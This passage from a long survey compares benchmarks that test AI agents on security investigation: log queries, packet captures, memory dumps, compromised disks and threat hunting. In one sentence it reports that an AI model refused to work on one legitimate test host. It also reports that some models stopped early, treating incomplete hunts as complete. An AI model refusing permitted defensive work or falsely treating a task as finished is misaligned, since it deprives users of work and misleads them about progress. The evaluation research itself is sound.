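| Examples, reflection | up to 3 | 0.563 | 0.452 | 0.414 |

Among the single-attempt methods, Expel did best on all three models. On GPT-4o it needed nine turns instead of the basic prompt's eleven, but cost about 1.6 times as much because its prompts were longer. The advice about alerts made a large difference to GPT-4o-mini but little to GPT-4o, while worked examples helped both. The small reasoning model o3-mini gained little from any of the single-attempt methods.

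A real security team could not get the higher scores in the lower half of the table. Best-of-N and reflection both use the true reward to decide whether the agent should try again, and best-of-N also uses it to pick the winning attempt. In a real investigation the true reward is unknown, so the agent would have to judge for itself whether its answer was sound. The 16-step run gives little reason to expect that it would judge well.

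This also undermines a comparison in Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft observed that new models were approaching, but not surpassing, the 56.3% reached with the best prompting techniques. That figure matches GPT-4o's result with retries guided by the true score. GPT-5's 56.2% is more impressive because it came from an ordinary run.

The retries suggest that agents' failures are not just bad luck. If GPT-4o with worked examples had the same 35% chance on every attempt at every question, three attempts would raise its score to about 0.73, but it got 0.563. In a separate experiment with the basic prompt, ten attempts raised GPT-4o's average from about 0.29 to 0.62, so by this measure it failed at least 38% of the questions on all ten attempts. One reason may be that the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, making each attempt more like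 the last. An agent that starts in the wrong table for a bad reason will also probably do so again.

Reflection helped surprisingly little. It raised GPT-4o's score from 0.473 to 0.505 when the agent had the advice about alerts, but didn't raise it when the agent had worked examples. Most of the improvement came from giving the agent more attempts.

### Carrying lessons to the next attack

An agent that has investigated one attack should find the next one easier, at least at the same company, because the tables are the same. Wu and colleagues first tried to achieve this by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples. They trained GPT-4o on 253 successful runs by four OpenAI models, leaving out all runs from two of the eight attacks so they could test it on unfamiliar cases.

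The overall average barely changed, rising from 0.293 to 0.298. Weighted by the number of questions, the average rose from about 0.29 to 0.31 on the six attacks used for training but fell from about 0.30 to 0.22 on the two held-out attacks. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model became biased towards the attacks it had trained on. The evidence is limited, since one of the held-out attacks has only 11 questions and its drop from 0.364 to 0.091 amounts to three fewer correct answers. The model may also have learned poor habits from its training runs, because the researchers selected runs that reached the right answer, and a run can do that without good evidence.

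As an alternative, they propose reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts questions itself and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. According to *I2C-GRPO* (2026), researchers generally do not use it to train agents to investigate network traffic, even where a benchmark provides rewards for intermediate progress. *I2C-GRPO* applies it to a narrower problem, the triage of alerts about denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic.

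A cheaper option is to leave the model unchanged and give it notes. *Continual Learning, Not Training* (Jaglan and Barnes, 2025) presents ATLAS, a system in which GPT-5 acts as a teacher for the smaller GPT-5-mini. The teacher monitors the student's queries and provides comments, which the system condenses into short guides for later questions.

In one example, the student had to find the SID behind suspicious activity on a computer. It first gave an unverified answer without properly inspecting the relevant logs. The teacher told it to survey the logs, start with three named tables, connect the records by computer, and verify that the SID appeared in the results. With these notes in its prompt, the student listed the tables, described one of them, filtered by computer and time, combined the records, and found the right SID. A separate run without the notes used 304,389 tokens and never found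 it.

Jaglan and Barnes ran ATLAS on the 98 questions about the ransomware attack. It succeeded on 54.1% of them, compared with 48.0% for GPT-5 working alone. As the notes accumulated, the student's average token use fell from 100,810 on the first 25 questions to 67,002 on the last 38, while its success rate stayed almost the same, at 52.0% and 52.6%. The growing collection of notes seems to have made the investigations shorter without making them more accurate. Since all the questions concerned the same attack, some of the notes may have helped because they were specific to it.

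In a better test of the notes, Jaglan and Barnes froze them, removed the teacher, and ran GPT-5-mini on 100 questions about a different attack, a phishing campaign. They counted 41 answers as correct, compared with 28 in Microsoft's published results for the same model without notes. The true gain may be smaller, because part of the difference may come from their setup. On the ransomware attack, GPT-5-mini without notes or a teacher had scored 40.4% on 47 questions in their setup, but only 33.7% in Microsoft's results. Jaglan and Barnes also counted any reward of at least 0.4 as a success, which a wrong answer can reach through partial credit.

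Both attacks took place at Alpine Ski House, so a note naming three useful tables is as valid for the second as for the first. An agent that stays with one organisation would realistically have this advantage, but the result does not show that the notes would help at a company with different logs.

### Supplying the schema

If much of what an agent learns is the names of tables and columns, a team could simply provide them. Saju and Azim (2026), in *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations*, did something like this for two commercial SIEMs, IBM QRadar and Google SecOps, which have their own query languages. An analyst describes the evidence needed, and their system puts three kinds of help into the model's prompt:

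- lists of the permitted keywords, functions and field names, with rules for the order of clauses
- extracts from the official documentation
- existing queries that served a similar purpose

The system finds existing queries by comparing the analyst's request with a short description of each query in a library. It gives the model only the most relevant ones as examples, so the prompt doesn't become enormous.

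Saju and Azim found that 88% of the system's queries ran without modification. They also measured how similar the queries were to reference versions on two scales from 0 to 1. The queries scored 0.384 on BLEU, which counts matching short sequences of words, and 0.731 on ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Both scores were more than twice those of a model without the extra help. SynRAG, an earlier system by Saju and colleagues, used syntax lists and documentation but did not search by descriptions of queries. It scored only 0.129 on BLEU, but 85% of its queries ran. If the two evaluations are comparable, the newer system's queries look much more like an expert's but are only slightly more likely to run.

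Neither measure shows that a query finds the right evidence. In the 16-step run, a full list of tables and columns might have saved seven steps (five lookups and two errors), but the query for 11:01:27 would still have run without error and returned nothing.

Saju and Azim have more direct evidence that their queries are useful. They asked models to assign real incident tickets to one of seven closing categories, such as false positive or successful external attack. Adding evidence from the generated queries raised accuracy from 78.3% to 90.0%. But their system receives a description of the evidence to look for, while an agent on ExCyTIn-Bench has to work that out from one query to the next.

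## 2026: packet captures, memory dumps and the disks of compromised machines

Before a log reaches a database, software extracts the times, addresses and account names and puts each in a labelled column. Packet captures, memory dumps and disk snapshots have no such columns. The agent gets a file or a folder of files and a command line, and has to choose a program that can read them.

To look for a port scan in a packet capture, an agent can have Tshark print the sender, recipient and port number of every packet, then use ordinary Linux commands to sort the lines and count the repeats. A machine that tries many ports on one other machine will stand out, but only if the agent thinks to count by port. If it counts packets per machine instead, the command still runs without an error, but it lists the busiest machines, which may have nothing to do with a scan.

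Evidence in files also comes in layers. In the haulage firm's case, the script might be inside the spreadsheet, which is attached to an email contained in a packet capture. The agent needs a different program to open each layer, and if it can't extract the spreadsheet, it can't read the script.

### An early test on packet captures

De Santis, Huang and colleagues (2025) published *CFA-Bench*, one of the first tests of this kind. They set up 13 kinds of network service, such as databases and web servers, attacked them through publicly known flaws and recorded the traffic. The 20 recordings range from 12 packets to nearly 10,000. For each one, the agent had to name the service under attack, decide whether it was vulnerable and whether the attack succeeded, and identify the flaw by its number in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. It could read packets with Tshark and search the web.

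All the agents used GPT-4o. A plain ReAct agent named the right service in 42.3% of runs and the right flaw in 14.3%. For a second version, which also summarized its progress at each step, the rates were 37.5% and 7.5%. A third version kept the summaries and added separate prompts for thoughts and actions. It named the right service in 22.5% of runs and never named the right flaw. De Santis and colleagues conclude that the extra structure made the model lose focus.

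The reported scores for judging whether an attack succeeded are probably a mistake. The three agents' scores (13.3%, 23.5% and 17.3%) are almost identical to the average numbers of steps they took (13.3, 23.3 and 17.3), so somebody may have copied the wrong row. The scores are also far below the 75% that an agent would have got by always answering yes, since 15 of the 20 attacks succeeded.

The recordings contain only the attack's traffic, which made the test easier than real work because the agent didn't have to separate that traffic from anything else. But the test was harder in another respect, because the packet reader fetched the contents of one packet at a time, so counting across a whole recording was laborious.

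### Plan, execute, summarise

SIABench, which Jajodia and colleagues published in March 2026, gives the agent a full command line and more kinds of evidence. Its main part has 25 scenarios with 229 questions, and a separate part covers alert triage. The scenarios come from free exercises on three training sites for security analysts. The evidence includes packet captures, memory dumps, logs, phishing emails, phishing kits, and malicious files such as PDFs and programs.

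The agent works on one question at a time, repeatedly planning, executing commands and summarising their output. This is the ReAct loop with an added step, in which the model summarises each command's output before it plans again. The commands run on a virtual machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many security tools.

Jajodia and colleagues removed parts of this design to see what each contributed. Without summaries of tool output, GPT-5's score on the memory scenarios fell from 76.3% to 64.9%, but its score on malicious files rose slightly, from 75.7% to 77.2%. Memory tools print very long listings, whereas a short script needs no summary. This doesn't really contradict the earlier result with GPT-4o, because the summaries in CFA-bench covered the agent's own progress rather than tool output.

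GPT-5 scored lower on every kind of evidence when it was asked all of a scenario's questions at once instead of one by one. On packet captures, its score fell from 88.4% to 74.7%. Investigators in real cases aren't given a series of questions one by one, so the higher score partly reflects guidance they wouldn't have.

### Taking the clue out of the question

Other questions, besides the one that assumed a port scan, also gave students clues. Jajodia and colleagues changed questions to ask first whether something had happened, and removed the names of technologies and the number of items to find. They also dropped questions that needed outside knowledge, such as the name of a ransomware family.

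One question about a memory dump was originally "What is the full URL of the PHP file that the attacker visited?" The word "PHP" supplied a search term, because files written in PHP, a programming language for websites, usually have names ending in ".php". Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the dump for that ending and found the address. The new version asked whether there was any evidence that the attacker had visited an address pointing to a file, and if so, which one. Given this version, the same model searched for endings such as ".exe" and ".zip", found only system files, tried a few other approaches and gave up.

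Rewording the question can also help. When the port-scan question assumed a scan had happened, GPT-4o-mini looked up which machines had exchanged traffic and named the wrong one. It counted connections by port and named the right machine when the question was reworded to ask first for evidence of a scan. Its reasoning was still weak, because it cited 6,365 connections mainly to a single port, whereas a port scan tries many ports.

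These are single cases, so they don't show how much the rewording changed scores overall. Fourteen security researchers and professionals reviewed a sample of the changes and mostly agreed that the new wording brought the questions closer to real investigations. Those with more than a year in a security operations centre were slightly less convinced. Jajodia and colleagues accept that the questions still guide the agent. They set out to test what a junior analyst does under direction, not open-ended investigation.

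### Results by type of evidence

The table shows the average share of a scenario's questions that three of the 11 models answered correctly.

| Evidence | Scenarios | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet captures | 8 | 87 | 88.5% | 88.4% | 50.6% |
| Memory dumps | 7 | 60 | 78.6% | 76.3% | 57.0% |
| Malicious files | 6 | 46 | 74.4% | 75.7% | 58.9% |
| Emails, phishing kits and logs | 4 | 36 | 84.5% | 80.5% | 72.6% |
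| All | 25 | 229 | 81.7% | 80.7% | 57.9% |

Packet captures show the greatest improvement since GPT-4o, but Sonnet 4.5, the best model, answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 scenarios, and GPT-5 did so in 5. Low counts are expected because each scenario has about nine questions. If each question had an independent 82% chance of a correct answer, only about four scenarios would be perfect, so the errors must be concentrated in some of the scenarios.

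Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.7% on easy memory scenarios, 85.0% on medium ones and 33.3% on the only hard one, which has 15 questions. That low score is weak evidence of how the model handles hard memory dumps in general, because it comes from a single scenario on which the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, with 53.3%. Sonnet 4.5 also answered all ten questions correctly in the only hard packet-capture scenario.

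Jajodia and colleagues also break the scores down by ATT&CK tactic. Sonnet 4.5 answered every question about reconnaissance but only 74% of those about defence evasion, which covers attempts to avoid detection, such as disguising a script. This fits the lower scores for malicious files. But the exact figures are doubtful, because several percentages for the two newer models don't correspond to a whole number of the questions listed.

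### How one mistake becomes several

An agent can fail a question by answering wrongly, giving up or running out of turns. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions, often after four or five failed attempts, and answered 19.2% wrongly. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, ran out of turns on 62.9%, typically because it kept repeating the same command. Sonnet 4.5 gave up on 1.6% and ran out of turns on 5.2%, but answered 11.5% wrongly.

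Newer models therefore fail less often, but when they fail, they are more likely to give a wrong answer than older models are. Wrong answers account for about 42% of GPT-4o's failures, 63% of Sonnet 4.5's and 77% of GPT-5's. An analyst can see when an agent has given up and take over, but may not notice a wrong answer. A long search may be a warning sign, since Sonnet 4.5 took about four and a half steps on average to reach a correct answer and about seven to reach a wrong one.

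Jajodia and colleagues found that weaker models often erred by giving a superficial answer, such as the address with the most packets. For Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the main cause of errors was that some questions depended on earlier ones. An agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from a packet capture, for example, also fails the later questions about what the PDF does. This would help to explain why the errors are concentrated in some scenarios. The other main cause was faulty commands, such as those with the wrong syntax or options.

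Quite different failures can therefore produce the same score of 82%. Nine separate mistakes in nine cases may be less serious for a security team than one failed extraction that leaves a whole branch of a single case unexplored.

### Had the models seen the answers?

Solutions to all 25 exercises are on the internet, so they may be in the models' training data. Jajodia and colleagues paraphrased the scenario descriptions, removed the names of companies and users, and gave files neutral names, such as "capture.pcap" instead of "lala.pcap". A model that had memorised a solution might still recognise an address or a program in the evidence.

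As a further check, Jajodia and colleagues tested three models on packet-capture exercises that appeared after the models' training data ended. On seven exercises with 68 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 60.3% right and GPT-4o 36.8%. They take these results as a sign that contamination had little influence, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was again ahead and the models again struggled to complete whole scenarios.

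The ranking is weak evidence, since memorised solutions could have raised both models' scores without changing their order. Both models scored lower on the new exercises than on SIABench's own packet captures (68.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50.6% for GPT-4o), even though the new exercises kept their original, more leading questions. The new exercises may have been harder, but a drop would also be expected if the models had seen some of the older solutions.

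GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions correctly on a different set of four newer exercises. GPT-4o answered 15 correctly on the same set, so the set was probably easy. Jajodia and colleagues left Sonnet 4.5, the model with the best score, out of this check because too few suitable exercises had appeared since its training data ended.

### Ten compromised machines

*SecRespond*, a test from July 2026, has no set questions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built ten cloud hosts for it, eight running Linux and two running Windows. They chose scenarios to resemble a sample of 372 real compromised hosts and attacked each machine over the network, so that the traces would arise as they do in a real break-in.

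The agent gets a read-only snapshot of the disk, along with the alerts, software flaws and weak settings that a security product reported. It has to reconstruct the attack, report on the flaws and settings, and write a plan for repairing the machine. By design, only 30 to 40% of the attacker's actions could trigger alerts. The others left only changed files and settings on the disk.

Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints, each covering one thing that a good response should find or deal with. Most checkpoints have two scores:

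- Detection is worth up to 3 points, one each for identifying the problem, citing specific evidence and attributing it to the right cause.
- Planning is worth up to 2 points, one for a correct repair and one for a complete repair, which includes checking that it worked and considering side effects.

Suppose the scheduled task SyncRates on the haulage firm's computer FIN-07 were a checkpoint. An agent that reported the task and quoted its file, but blamed a software supplier, would earn 2 of the 3 detection points. A plan to disable the task would earn 1 of the 2 planning points. It could earn the other by also including steps to restart the computer and check that the task had not returned and that the firm's genuine software still worked. An invented file or flaw cuts the detection score to zero, and dangerous advice without a warning does the same to the planning score.

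Wang and colleagues tested 23 models. The table shows the average scores of eight.

| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine hosts) | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

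Opus 4.7's averages leave out one host, which it refused to work on. On the other nine, Opus 4.6 averaged 77.9% for detection and 57.6% for planning, so Opus 4.7 was clearly better at planning but hardly better at detection. Small differences mean little with so few hosts. GLM-5.1, for example, scored 93.1% for detection on one host and 42.0% on another.

No model fully solved any host. GPT-5.5 came closest on detection, scoring 96.5% on a machine that the attacker had entered through a well-known flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library. Its planning score on that machine was 33.3%.

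### Models grading their own relatives

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded all the reports, and each score is the average of their three marks. All three were also among the 23 models tested, 11 of which came from the same developers as the judges. A judge might be biased towards its own reports or those of other models from the same developer.

Wang and colleagues found that no judge gave noticeably higher marks to models from its own family. Any two judges agreed on 72 to 75% of checkpoints, and they disagreed mostly because the GPT judge marked all models more strictly. The results don't suggest gross favouritism either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored near the bottom despite being one of the judges, while GLM and Qwen models did well with no judge from their families.

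Averaging also limits the effect of one biased judge. On the nine hosts that Opus 4.7 completed, GLM-5.1 averaged 59.0% for planning, 6.7 points behind Opus 4.7. The Claude judge would have had to favour Opus 4.7 over GLM-5.1 by about 20 points to explain that lead. Opus 4.7's lead in detection is less secure. Qwen3.7 Max averaged 77.2% on the same nine hosts, and a bias of about five points in one judge would be enough to explain the difference.

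A human expert also graded ten reports on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' marks. The judges' marks differed from the expert's by 0.15 points on average, and the judges were slightly stricter. This is good evidence that the judges apply the checklist much as a person would. But the expert used the same checklist, so the comparison can't show whether its criteria are the right ones.

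### What the alerts leave out

Across all 23 models, the average detection score was 75.4% for intrusion artefacts, such as malicious programs, files and network addresses, but 58.8% for persistence mechanisms. On one of the Linux hosts, for example, the attacker guessed the administrator's password, installed a program that mines cryptocurrency and cleared the sign-in log. To keep the program running, the attacker set up three persistence mechanisms: a scheduled task, a background service and a change to `.bashrc`, a script that runs when the administrator opens a command line.

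The security product raised five alerts, for the password guessing, the mining program, its network connection, the scheduled task and a change to what starts automatically, which was probably the new service. All 23 models got full detection marks for the scheduled task and the service, but fifteen, including Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1, got none for the change to `.bashrc`. A team that followed one of those fifteen models' plans would remove the scheduled task and the service but leave the `.bashrc` change to run the next time the administrator logged in.

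An alert gives the agent a name or path to search for, and the agent can tell when it has explained the alert. It has no such lead to a change that no alert reported, so to find one reliably it would have to check every place where Linux can start a program. Models rarely did this. One checkpoint on this host gave up to 3 points for such a search, and no model averaged more than 0.67.

But agents sometimes find silent changes. On another Linux host, where the attacker also changed the administrator's `.bashrc` without triggering an alert, nearly every model found the change. Perhaps it mentioned a file the agents were already tracing, so they found it by searching for the file's name. Models also differ in how they investigate. On the Log4j host, only the GPT models found a malicious login script and an access key that the attacker had added, neither of which had raised an alert.

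An investigation that follows the alerts can also leave the attacker's entry point unfixed. On one of the Windows hosts, the attacker guessed the password of a helpdesk account, then took control of the machine through a service with badly set permissions. Most of the alerts came from what happened afterwards. Nearly all the models found the later damage but missed how the attacker got in, and only Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing both the password and the permissions.

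The tools may have caused part of the trouble. The evidence was in Windows event logs and the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. The instructions suggested reading these with `strings`, which extracts readable text from a file but loses much of its structure. An agent with a proper event-log reader might have done better.

### Compared with a conventional scanner

Wang and colleagues also ran a commercial scanner on the disks. The scanner compares files with a database of known malware, installed software with a list of known flaws, and settings with fixed rules. It scored 43.6% for intrusion artefacts and 2.1% for persistence mechanisms, while the average agent scored 75.4% and 58.8%.

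The comparison is slightly unfair to the scanner. The agents had the alerts, while the scanner had only the disk. On the mining host, those alerts pointed to at least one of the three persistence mechanisms and probably two. One of the three detection points is also for attributing a problem to its cause, which a bare list of findings can hardly earn. Still, neither disadvantage explains a score of 2.1%. A scanner that looks for known malicious files is unlikely to report a new scheduled task or an extra line in a login script, because legitimate software creates these too, whereas an agent can read the line and see what it starts.

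The scanner did better on known software flaws, scoring 50.0%, ahead of four of the 23 models. Checking version numbers against a list also costs far less than running an agent, so it would be sensible to run the scanner first and give its results to the agent.

### Finding a problem and repairing it

Every model scored higher on average for detection than for planning. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to incomplete repairs. A typical plan stopped the malicious program and deleted its file, but didn't replace stolen passwords, block the attacker's address or check that legitimate services still worked. Missed detections add to the gap, because an agent can't plan to remove something it hasn't found.

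The size of the gap between the detection and planning scores is hard to interpret because they use different scales. An agent that found everything and proposed a correct repair each time, but never mentioned checks or side effects, would get 100% for detection and 50% for planning. Incomplete repairs don't explain every low score. On the mining host, GPT-5.5 got full detection marks for the mining program but averaged 0.33 out of 2 for its plan. Two of the three judges must have given the plan 0, although a correct but incomplete repair should earn 1 point. Either the plan lacked a usable step, or the judges thought it was dangerous.

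The instructions probably affect the scores too. For the Linux hosts, the agent had to write a structured plan in order of priority and recommend backup or quarantine over deletion. The instructions didn't require checks that the repairs had worked, but the judges took off marks when these were missing. A low planning score may therefore mean that a model left out checks it could easily have written if instructed to.

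A further experiment supports this. Wang and colleagues gave agents written routines from a commercial incident-response product. The routines included general steps for investigating a machine and templates for reports and repair plans, but no answers for any particular host. With them, GPT-5.4's planning score on the mining host rose from 26% to 83%. A template that prompts the agent to include checks could account for much of the increase.

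The effect on detection is more impressive, because a template for writing a plan can't reveal a hidden login script. With the routines, Opus 4.7's detection score for persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, which suggests that it could find many of them but had not looked in the right places. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell with the routines, by 12 points on one host and 11 on another, possibly because it stopped once it had worked through the listed categories.

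The judges graded the plans by reading them and did not carry them out on a copy of the machine, so even a perfect planning score would not prove that the attacker had lost access.

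## 2026: hunting for an attack with few clues or none

A hunting agent has no question or alert from which to take its first search term, so it has to start from a hypothesis about what an intruder might have done. At the haulage firm, the hypothesis might be that someone stole a password, and the agent would search the sign-in log for IP addresses new to the firm. Most of the results would be hotels and home connections.

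If the query turns up nothing suspicious, the agent has ruled out very little, because the intruder may have got in some other way. The agent also has no clear point at which to stop searching. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) contrasts this with attacking, which has a clear "win state", such as gaining full control of a machine.

In earlier tests, agents seemed to struggle when they had no alerts to guide them. GPT-4o's reward on ExCyTIn-Bench fell when Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables, and on SecRespond most models missed a change to a login script that no alert had reported. Three tests from 2026 study searches with few or no clues more directly, but they differ considerably in how much information they give the agent at the start.

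### Flagging every malicious event

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) uses 106 attack procedures from a public collection of recorded Windows logs. Its software assembles the recordings into campaigns, shifts the times and disguises the names, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memorised originals. For each campaign, the agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records to query in SQL. It has to submit the exact timestamp of every malicious event, and each correct timestamp counts as a flag.

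The April 2026 paper describes the task as having no questions or hints. That may be slightly too strong, because agents received a threat briefing along with the database, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. Agents could make up to 50 queries.

Chona and colleagues report results for five models on 26 campaigns, which cover all but one of the procedures. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, flagging 3.8% of the malicious events on average. No model found every flag in any run. To pass, a model had to reach 50% recall on every ATT&CK tactic. Opus 4.6 reached it on 5 of 13 tactics, while GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached it on none.

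A wider comparison of 11 models across more than 880 runs gave similar results. Black Hat MEA reports that Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of flags at an average cost of $17.98 per run, GPT-5 found 2.24% at $1.07, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% at $0.19. Opus 4.6 found about three times as many flags as Gemini 3 Flash at nearly 100 times the cost.

### What 3.8% means

Jacobs reports that in the same test Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic, which doesn't fit the conclusion that it missed 96% of each attack. The model scored 63% on its best tactic, resource development (an attacker's preparations, such as obtaining tools), and 25% on collection (gathering data to steal).

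Overall recall is a weighted average of the recall on each tactic:

overall recall = (*n*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n*<sub>13</sub>*r*<sub>13</sub>) / (*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n*<sub>13</sub>)

where *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of malicious events under tactic *i* and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the share of them that the agent flagged. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component. If collection was the model's worst tactic, as Jacobs implies, its overall recall on the same events should have been at least 25%. The scores for tactics must therefore count or average something differently. Perhaps a few flagged events earned credit for a whole technique, or perhaps a campaign with two events of some kind had as much weight as one with two thousand.

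Either way, the figure is probably low largely because agents had to find every malicious event. Suppose the script on FIN-07 had opened 196 customer files, and each opening counted as a malicious event in addition to the four already described. An agent that flagged only those four would have a recall of 2%, even though it had found how the intruder got in, which machines were affected and where the data could have gone. A security team would also want the list of stolen files, but it would hardly conclude that the agent had missed 98% of the attack.

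Chona and colleagues derived the labels from Sigma rules, which are detection rules in a public format that teams can convert for different SIEMs. A conventional product running the same rules should find most of the labelled events, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent can find what rules miss. An agent may also get no credit for finding a malicious record that no rule covers.

Exact timestamps are probably a smaller obstacle, since an agent can copy them from its query results, though it could still miss flags when Windows records one action in two logs with slightly different timestamps. The limit of 50 queries doesn't seem to have been decisive for every model either. Jacobs reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro levelled off at around 2%, and that such mid-priced models often stopped early, treating the task as complete.

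So 3.8% exaggerates the failure, but even by the more generous measure, the best model found less than half the evidence on 8 of the 13 tactics.

The benchmark's makers also have a commercial interest in this result. Ambuj Kumar, one of the three authors, is the founder and chief executive of Simbian, which sells AI agents for security operations and threat hunting. Simbian argues that models need a "harness", software that supplies information about the organisation and structures the search, and claims 95% accuracy for its own system in customers' networks. That figure isn't comparable with 3.8%, because accuracy counts correct dismissals as well as detections. If 95% of a company's alerts were harmless, a product that dismissed them all would be 95% accurate. Testing Simbian's product on the same 26 campaigns would give a more useful comparison.

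Simbian tested the models, all from April 2026 or earlier, in a simple ReAct loop. In MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*, Kumar predicts that models "will continue to be better at attacks, but not at defense". The benchmark can't establish that, because it didn't test attacking ability or any later models.

### Three alerts, one of them real

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a little more to start with. The team, at Zhongguancun Laboratory and separate from the SecRespond team, used published reports to reconstruct 56 attacks by advanced persistent threats (APTs), skilled intruders who may stay in a network for months. Software generated 16.4 million records of the attacks and ordinary activity. The main experiments, from September 2026, use ten of the attacks, in which about one record in 1,200 is malicious.

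The agent receives a queue of three alerts. One comes from the attack and two from harmless activity, but the agent knows only that some may be false alarms. Each alert comes with a lookup that the agent must run before interpreting it. The agent is told that an empty result doesn't prove a false alarm, since the original record may no longer exist. After the three lookups, the agent chooses its own searches, with a limit of 50,000 output tokens, and writes a report that cites individual records.

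To score the agent, Wang and colleagues list the attacker's actions and work out which combinations of records would establish each one. In one attack, for example, the intruder placed a file named `error2.aspx` on a web server. The agent needs both the record of the file's creation, which identifies the program responsible only by a number, and a second record that links that number to the web server software. With all the logs available, about 70% of the actions that the records can establish require at least two records, and 63% can be established by more than one combination.

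This is fairer than requiring every malicious timestamp, because an agent can show that an action occurred without listing all its traces. The table shows how often an agent's searches returned enough evidence, and how often its report cited enough, for actions that the available logs can establish. The figures combine all the logging conditions described below.

| Model | Evidence retrieved | Evidence cited |
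|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 30.6% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 18.3% | 4.3% |

GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in any of the three tests, came first on both measures. Its own searches clearly contributed a lot to its success. With all logs available, the required lookups alone returned sufficient evidence for 16.4% of the actions, while GPT-6 Astra's full investigations reached 80.3%.

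The first measure counts a record as retrieved as soon as a search returns its identifier, even if the agent sees only a preview and ignores it. The second requires the agent to use what it found. Both are forms of recall, so neither falls if the agent also blames the intruder for harmless activity. Every case contains an attack, so the measures don't test whether an agent would report one where none occurred.

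GPT-6 Astra typically produced about 9,800 tokens, a fifth of its allowance, so it didn't miss actions because it ran out of tokens. When it found only some of the actions, it typically made 14 more queries after the last one that established a new action. MiniMax-M3 typically made 27. Some of these queries may have been checks on earlier findings, which are useful even if they don't raise the score. But after 14 queries without establishing a new action, an agent can't easily tell whether it has finished or is searching in the wrong place.

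### When the logs are incomplete

Real organisations rarely keep every record, so Wang and colleagues repeated the investigations with different parts of the logs removed. The table's second column shows the share of 75 actions that the remaining records could still establish. The other columns show how often two models retrieved sufficient evidence for the actions that could still be established.

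| Logs available | Actions still possible to establish | GPT-6 Astra | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.3% | 80.3% | 59.0% |
| Records from computers only | 85.3% | 79.5% | 34.1% |
| Network records only | 37.3% | 77.8% | 50.0% |
| Only the last 4 to 8 hours | 65.3% | 62.2% | 43.2% |
| Half of the network event groups, plus all records from computers | 94.7% | 74.2% | 38.7% |
| All except the evidence for one chosen action | 85.3% | 79.2% | 43.8% |
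| All except an equal number of harmless records | 97.3% | 71.8% | 46.2% |

The largest losses in the second column come from the limits of the available logs, not from the agent. With network records alone, even a perfect investigator could establish little more than a third of the actions. Keeping only a few hours of logs also reduces what an investigator can establish, because these attacks lasted from an hour and a half to almost a day and the earliest traces may be gone.

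The models' scores are harder to compare from row to row because each row covers a somewhat different set of cases. The network-only scores, for example, rest on just 18 actions. Wang and colleagues therefore made a stricter comparison using 32 actions whose relevant evidence was the same whether the models searched all the logs or only records from computers. MiniMax-M3 retrieved sufficient evidence for 62.5% of these actions with all the logs, but only 40.6% without the network logs. All five GPT models did better without the network logs, perhaps because they had fewer places to search.

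One pair of runs shows how an agent can miss evidence it could still retrieve. With all the logs, an agent using MiniMax-M3 searched the web server's records and found the two needed to explain `error2.aspx`. In the second run, the agent queried a web-access log that was unavailable and never retrieved the two records, although both were still there and it had received a list of the available logs at the start.

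The overall scores can hide such losses. Across the 11 models, citation coverage fell only from 27.5% to 25.9% without the network logs. But of the 124 cases in which a model's report had supported an action with all the logs available, 44 (35.5%) lost that support, while 37 other cases gained it. Wang and colleagues present this loss as a hidden effect of changing the logs.

In the paper's control experiment, which removed only harmless records, 21 of 81 previously supported cases (about 26%) also lost their support. The two comparisons involve different cases, so the difference between 35.5% and 26% is not a precise estimate of the effect of the missing logs. Still, much of the instability probably comes from running the same agent twice, with the missing logs adding to it. This matters to security teams because a second run on unchanged evidence may well support different parts of the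 attack.

### A simulated company full of distractions

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) varied the noise instead. All five authors work at the vendor Legion Security. Their simulator creates a company whose employees have their own devices, working hours and habits, and generates logs of sign-ins, emails, files, programs, network traffic and cloud activity. The two simulated companies are a healthcare firm with more than 300 employees and about 600,000 events, and a technology firm with more than two million events.

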